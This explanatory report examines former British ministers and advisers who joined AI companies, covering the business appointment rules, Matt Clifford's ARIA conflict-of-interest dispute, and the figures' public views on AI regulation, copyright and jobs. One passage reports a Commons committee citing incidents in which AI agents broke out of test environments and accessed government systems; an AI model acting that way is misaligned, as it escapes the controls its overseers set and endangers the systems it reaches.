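Osborne was chancellor of the exchequer until July 2016. Cabinet Office rules required him to seek advice on new jobs until July 2018, and OpenAI announced that it had hired him in December 2025, more than seven years after that requirement ended. Because he didn't need a ruling, there is no official account of his past dealings with the company and no list of restrictions on his work for it. He must still protect privileged information, but what he has from 2016 is of little use to an AI company.

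Osborne's contacts are a different matter, because his job is to deal with governments. He is the managing director in charge of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with national governments on AI infrastructure, public services and skills. OpenAI had already announced data-centre projects under the programme in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. It had also signed an agreement with Britain in July 2025, covering infrastructure, the use of AI in the public sector and the exchange of technical information. ACOBA described this agreement in the Microsoft letter because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. The agreement came five months before OpenAI announced Osborne's appointment, so it can't be credited to his work there.

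In September 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UK, its main British building project, which was to provide data centres with Nscale and the chipmaker Nvidia. It paused the project in April 2026, after the former chancellor had joined the company. Nothing in the official record indicates what part he played in the project. The most useful records for his case are probably the lists of ministers' meetings that departments publish. Judging by the extracts in Sunak's Microsoft letter, these give a date, the organisations involved and a few words on the subject, which is enough to establish that a meeting took place but not what anyone asked for.

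### Matt Clifford

Clifford was working for the British state when he agreed to join Anthropic. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups, and in July 2022 became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. He also advised both Conservative and Labour governments on AI. He represented Sunak in the run-up to the AI Safety Summit in 2023, led the work on Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan in 2024, and became AI opportunities adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in January 2025. He left that post at the end of July 2025 for personal reasons, according to TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025), but remained chair of ARIA.

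On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role* describes the job as full-time. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he would be part of a policy team of 70 and lead the company's work with governments outside North America, including Britain's. Clifford said that people everywhere want "real agency" over how AI is built and used in their societies, and that Anthropic takes this seriously.

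#### Whether the rules covered his advisory work

The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* almost certainly did not apply to Clifford's time as the prime minister's adviser, because they cover only the civil service. Despite his title, he was neither a minister nor a special adviser. In an answer reproduced in Clark (2025), *Matt Clifford*, the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the post was unpaid and that he had been "directly appointed" to it. Under the UK government's *Direct appointments* (2022), people who take such posts are office holders, not civil servants.

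A senior special adviser who left on the same day as Clifford would have needed approval for any new job until the end of July 2027. Clifford joined Anthropic 13 months after leaving and needed no approval relating to his work for Starmer.

He did have to accept other restrictions, mainly on his investments. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists shares in dozens of young companies. His terms barred him from making new investments in AI while he was an adviser and, for ten weeks after he left, from advising Entrepreneur First or the AI companies in its portfolio. That period ended in October 2025. The published terms do not mention taking a job at an AI company afterwards. The model terms in the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), issued after he left, have the same gap. They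 include a lasting duty of confidentiality but no waiting period or ban on lobbying.

Someone had already made a freedom of information request about his shares in Faculty, an AI company. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) said that officials had no count of the conflicts identified during his work on the action plan. The department published his declaration of interests the same day, and he later sold the shares.

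#### The dispute over ARIA

The chairmanship of ARIA came under different rules, set out in the UK government's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019). Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, and they assessed under this code whether he could hold both jobs, according to a later letter to MPs from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). In August the department's interim permanent secretary agreed that Clifford could stay as chair, provided he stood aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and did not let the company profit from information he received at ARIA.

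When the news came out on 2 September, Anthropic defended the arrangement, saying that ARIA and the business ministry had both agreed to it and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that combining the two jobs created a "clear conflict of interest". In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information and whether it would ever judge a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

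Her question about information exposed the main weakness of the August plan. A chair who leaves the room when Anthropic is discussed still learns about the other companies and technologies that the agency is considering. Tom Darling, who runs the AI campaign group The New Contract, made this point in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. He wrote that Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, and that ARIA's chair could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy next. Anthropic's point about who controls spending does not address this problem. The department's ban on using such information covers it, but the ban works only if Clifford can keep what he knows from one job out of his thinking in the other.

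Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA and announced it the next day. In a statement quoted in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026), he said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from the agency's work. *The Guardian* reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford told Darling on X that nobody had asked him to resign. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) observed that the same facts fit both accounts. Both could be true if he made the decision himself because the criticism had made it hard to stay.

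After Clifford resigned, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, sent the business secretary six questions on 7 September in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked what criteria the department had used, how much weight it had given to appearances, whether it would publish its assessment, and whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and large technology companies.

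McDonald's reply to Onwurah on 18 September was the government's fullest defence. Officials had followed the code, he wrote, and had kept the safeguards under review. Clifford would remain as chair until 6 November so that the handover was orderly. (Darling's article gives the period as six months, but it was two.) For those weeks the department added further safeguards:

- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
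- Clifford would stand aside from decisions on the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit the company.
- He would not use the chairmanship to promote Anthropic or help it to raise money.
- ARIA would report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were being used.

McDonald called this a "comprehensive framework". It was stricter than the August plan as he described it, even though that plan was meant for a chair who would be staying on. This suggests that the department had either asked for too little in August or was responding to the criticism in September. McDonald did not say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal, and he did not release the original assessment, but he asked officials to look at ways to improve how the department handles conflicts.

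None of the safeguards he listed stops Clifford from lobbying the rest of the British government for Anthropic. Booth-Smith, who had left government 11 months before ACOBA published his letter, could not approach any part of it for the company until his two years were up. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI more recently than Booth-Smith had, and his job at Anthropic is to deal with governments.

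Darling wants a legally binding waiting period for anyone who moves from making policy to a company affected by it. To apply to someone like Clifford, the law would have to cover unpaid outside advisers as well as ministers and civil servants. Ministers appoint these advisers for their expertise, often for a few months at a time, and people with businesses to run might refuse if the role barred them from working in their own industry afterwards. A ban only on lobbying would restrict them less, and it would address Darling's main complaint, Clifford's access to senior politicians and officials.

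## What they have said in public about regulating AI

Rishi Sunak has discussed whether to pass laws on AI both as prime minister and as a paid adviser to AI companies, so his statements offer the best before-and-after comparison. The records of Nick Clegg, George Osborne, Matt Clifford and Verity Harding have more gaps.

### Sunak on AI laws

A week before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak (2023) warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme case, humanity could lose control of it. He did not propose a law, saying "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", because the government wanted to encourage innovation and nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. But he thought the companies should not be left "marking their own homework", so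 the government would set up an AI Safety Institute to test their models.

At the end of the summit, Sunak went a little further and said that "binding requirements will likely be necessary" eventually, once the institute's tests had produced the evidence for them, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). He said legislation would take too long for the moment, and that "so far we've got the co-operation we need".

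In November 2025, a month after announcing his jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic, Sunak told the columnist Parmy Olson, "The right thing to do here is not to regulate." He said companies such as OpenAI were working well with the researchers in London who tested their models. In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, Olson (2025) concluded that his view had "softened considerably". The column also ran in the Indian newspaper *Mint* as *Soft-pedalling AI regulation is like playing with fire*, in which Olson (2025) called the change a U-turn by Sunak, who had once wanted Britain to be the "home of AI safety regulation".

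Olson is only partly right. Sunak was arguing against early legislation two years before either company hired him. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute picked out that argument in reactions that the University of Oxford (2023) published on the day of the speech. Sunak's reason was also an old one. When Olson suggested that the companies might stop volunteering for tests, Sunak answered, "So far we haven't reached that point", which is close to what he had said at Bletchley. The real difference is that he no longer admitted that binding rules would probably come, though a short answer to a columnist is weak evidence that he had abandoned the idea.

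Six months later Sunak sounded keener on rules again. Anthropic had held back the general release of Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that attackers could have used it as a weapon. Sunak discussed the decision with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on Smith's podcast *Tools and Weapons*, in an episode called "AI's Mythos Moment" recorded around May 2026. He said that, as a "bare minimum", companies developing models above some threshold should submit them to an independent expert body, preferably one linked to government so it could draw on what the security services know. He added that nobody had settled where the threshold should be or who should decide on access to a dangerous model, and that "we probably can't just have an ad hoc approach to this anymore".

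Cyberattacks had become his main worry. He thought that big banks could probably protect themselves but smaller financial firms and utilities could not, and that AI made it much easier for criminals and hostile states to automate attacks. He still wanted the rules to be narrow. He was proud that his government had passed no new AI legislation, and he criticised the European Union's AI Act as a top-down law of several hundred pages. He talked of "guidelines, guardrails" and a framework, but did not say outright that Parliament should make testing compulsory.

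The two jobs may have made Sunak less willing to regulate in November, but by May he had become more willing. His position in May also suited his employers. Smith had just argued that relying on companies' good nature would not work for long, and that companies needed countries to accept one another's tests so that they did not have to repeat them in every country. Sunak agreed with both points. He acknowledged that he might be biased, saying "I would say this, wouldn't I?", when he praised Anthropic for discussing Mythos with the American government.

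British MPs have since argued against relying on voluntary tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model or to stop a dangerous one. The committee pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Voluntary access may work well for years, as Sunak says it has, and still fail when a company is hiding something or trying to beat a competitor, which is when access matters most.

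### Sunak on jobs and tax

In 2026 Sunak also began to argue that AI might destroy jobs faster than it creates them. He told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that earlier technologies had displaced workers in one area but left other areas where they could find work, whereas AI was affecting many occupations at once and spreading much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the internet took seven years.

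Sunak's remedy, which he gave on Smith's podcast, is for governments to reduce taxes on employment and "ideally eliminate them". An employer in Britain pays National Insurance on a worker's wages but no equivalent tax on AI that does the same work. City AM's *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring* summarises an article for *The Times* in which he warned that this gap could matter more as businesses adopt AI. Employer National Insurance raises more than £100bn a year. Sunak accepted that the money would have to come from elsewhere but did not say where.

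This is a clearer reversal than the one Olson described. As chancellor, Sunak raised National Insurance for employers and workers by 1.25 percentage points from April 2022 to pay for health and social care, and Liz Truss's government cancelled the increase that autumn. He no longer has a budget to balance, which may be enough to explain the change.

It is also hard to say whether his proposal helps AI companies. Cheaper workers would make software that replaces them less attractive, which is against his employers' interest. But the main rival proposal, a levy on companies that replace workers with AI, would hurt AI companies more. City AM reports that ministers have so far rejected such a levy.

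Sunak told Elliott that if the public went on distrusting AI, its benefits might be lost because it would be "regulated or banned or just not adopted", a fear any company selling AI would share. Elliott calls Sunak "a man who is, after all, paid to keep the regulators at bay", though the official description of his jobs was milder.

### Clegg on open models and copyright

At Meta, Clegg defended the company's practice of publishing its Llama models for others to download, run and modify. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, he told the BBC that outside scrutiny would make such models safer. He also said that existing language models were in many ways "quite stupid" and far from posing the dangers people feared, which Sunak discussed in a speech three months later.

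The usual objection to open release is that a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The MPs' committee made a similar point in November 2026, when it asked for stronger safeguards before any "irreversible release". Open release also suited Meta commercially. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it could give away what OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to sell. Rules that held developers responsible for every later use of a model would have hurt Meta more than those two companies. Clegg's complaint that Europe's rules were unclear and would delay new products there also served Meta's interest, though Sunak has criticised the EU in much the same way.

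Clegg made his most disputed argument in May 2025, after leaving Meta. Parliament was considering a data bill, and musicians and writers wanted it to protect their work from companies that train AI on it without permission. Clegg thought artists should be able to opt out, but said developers could not possibly ask everyone first. If Britain alone required them to, he said, it would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight".

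Hundreds of artists, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, had put the opposite case in an open letter earlier that month. They argued that creative people depend on copyright for their living, and that Britain would be giving their work away to a few powerful foreign companies. They supported an amendment by Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, that would have made AI companies disclose which works they had used, so that artists could tell whether anyone had infringed their rights.

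Clegg was therefore objecting to something more demanding than the amendment, which was about disclosure. His prediction is also too strong. A British consent rule might well push the training of large models abroad, but companies that build products on models trained elsewhere could carry on. He had left Meta by the time he said this, though he reportedly still held shares in it that January. Meta was then defending itself against authors' copyright claims in American courts.

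In his book *How to Save the Internet*, published in September 2025, Clegg warned that governments were breaking up the open internet with national controls, and urged democracies to agree on common rules instead. He has also called talk of British AI sovereignty "dishonest". When Elliott put that remark to Sunak, he agreed that complete independence was a fiction, but thought Britain could gain bargaining power by making itself "indispensable" in some part of the supply chain.

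In September 2026 Clegg told a conference in Amsterdam that AI labs can't keep "marking their own homework", a phrase Sunak had used in 2023. Leaving Meta may have freed him to say so. The incidents of 2026 had also changed many other people's minds, and his new company, the data centre firm Nscale, would not be among the companies assessed.

### Osborne on adoption

Osborne left the Treasury in 2016, before ministers were debating AI safety, so his time in office offers little to compare with what he says for OpenAI. A month after the company announced his appointment, Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, argued that countries which are slow to use AI will fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. By "capability overhang" he meant the gap between people who make full use of AI and everyone else. He offered these figures, all from OpenAI's own data:

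- The typical "power user" relies on about seven times as much of the models' advanced "thinking capabilities" as the typical user.
- Among the more than 70 countries that use ChatGPT most, some use three times as much of these capabilities per person as others.
- Vietnam and Pakistan are among the leading users of tools that carry out tasks for the user, so the gap does not depend on income alone.

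The figures measure how much people use OpenAI's product, and power users would be expected to use it more. Osborne wrote that the differences "already translate into real productivity gains". His argument depends on this claim, but the article gives no figures for it. Countries may well gain by adopting AI quickly. Sunak thinks so too, and told chief executives in March 2026 that speed of adoption is "everything". But Osborne's solution was for governments to form partnerships with OpenAI, which employs him to arrange them.

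By December 2026 he was talking more about rules. At Gitex, a technology fair in Dubai, he said that governments, not private companies, have the authority to regulate AI, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات لاعب رئيسي في المشهد العالمي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). He said OpenAI and other leading developers were asking for legislation, which he thought was unusual for technology companies. He also said the risks should not halt innovation. *Gitex 2026* (Cabral, 2026) reported the speech under a headline that governments are in charge, "not Sam Altman", OpenAI's chief executive.

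OpenAI had taken this position before Osborne's speech in Dubai. In September its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, based on what a model can do. Osborne was representing the company, so his speech is good evidence of OpenAI's policy but poor evidence of what he would say if he worked elsewhere. His point about who is in charge also overlooks an important constraint, since a government can pass laws but will find it harder to pass one that a company dislikes if the country has built its schools and public services around that company's models.

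### Clifford on growth and agency

Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, more than a year and a half before he joined Anthropic. Most of its 50 recommendations were about growth. He wanted the state to increase its AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, create zones where developers could build data centres quickly, and set up a unit to support British AI companies. He wanted to keep Britain's light approach to regulation while continuing to fund the AI Safety Institute. He also took a position on copyright closer to Clegg's than to the artists', recommending that the rules on AI training be at least as competitive as the EU's.

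Much of this would help Anthropic, which needs customers, data centres and material to train on. It would help OpenAI, Google and British start-ups just as much, and Clifford had spent his career investing in start-ups. The support for British companies could also create competitors for his current employer.

His reasons for joining Anthropic also go back to 2024, when he told TIME that governments had established ways of talking to one another but "until last year they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic". He had been trying to fill that gap from the government's side. When he announced the new job in September 2026, The Stack quoted him as saying that decisions about AI's impact "shouldn't be made by any one actor".

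The campaigner Tom Darling replied in openDemocracy that Clifford's words about people having "real agency" over AI "ring hollow". Darling takes agency to mean that Britain owns successful AI companies and shares in the profits, and Clifford will now compete with those companies for contracts. Clifford seems to mean a say in how people build and use AI, whoever owns it, which a country could have while buying American models. But he doesn't say in his statement which decisions Anthropic should give up, or to whom, so nobody can yet hold him to it.

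Darling complains more broadly that people who take well-paid jobs at AI labs can no longer expect the public to treat them as independent. That is a reasonable rule for judging what Clifford says from now on, but it doesn't justify dismissing what he wrote in 2025.

### Harding on democratic limits

Harding, who was DeepMind's first head of policy, is the furthest of the five from the industry's usual position. In *AI Needs You* (2024), written after she left the company, she argues that democracies have set limits on powerful new technologies before and can do it again.

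One of her examples is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim territory in space. They did this during the Cold War, so rivalry between the United States and China need not rule out agreement on AI. Another is research on human embryos. After the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. In 1984 the committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory, and Parliament made this law in 1990. Harding argues that a clear limit reassured the public and so allowed the research to continue.

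This directly challenges Sunak's argument of October 2023, because Parliament set a limit without waiting until scientists fully understood embryos. Sunak's own favourite historical example supports the opposite view. He told Elliott that the printing press was invented in Germany but that the Dutch profited most from it, partly because they had no censorship laws or guilds to hold printers back.

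Harding's examples have weaknesses too. A 14-day limit is easy to check, but there is no agreed measure of when an AI model becomes dangerous. Parliament took six years to turn Warnock's report into law, and Sunak said at Bletchley that governments had to move faster than legislation allows. The space treaty bound the governments that were building the rockets, while private companies build AI. These objections do not weaken her strongest point, which is that the public accepted a controversial technology because somebody other than the scientists had set the limits.

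### Whether the jobs changed their views

Most of these views suit the speaker's employer at least partly, but that doesn't show that the job caused them. A company choosing a political adviser will prefer someone who already agrees with it. Sunak had publicly favoured testing over heavy regulation since 2023, so Anthropic and Microsoft could have chosen him because he already held that view.

Some people who do not work for AI companies hold similar views. Olson saw Sunak's change as part of a wider one among governments that hoped AI would revive their economies. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the serving business secretary, argued that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*. His argument is close to what Clegg said about copyright.

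Sunak told Smith that he decided to hold the Bletchley summit after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came to Downing Street together in 2023 and warned him about the risks. The next day he told his staff, "We need to do something about this." By his own account, a conversation with the companies changed British policy more than two years before he joined any of them, so comparing his statements before and after October 2025 would miss that influence.

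The most direct evidence that a job changed anyone's mind comes from Sunak. *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him as saying in March 2026 that "my work with the two technology companies has left me even more convinced" of how much and how quickly AI will change things. He wasn't talking about regulation, but views on the pace of change and on regulation are connected. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years may worry more about falling behind, as Sunak does when he urges businesses to adopt it. He may also worry more about the risks, and two months later Sunak asked for an end to the ad hoc approach.
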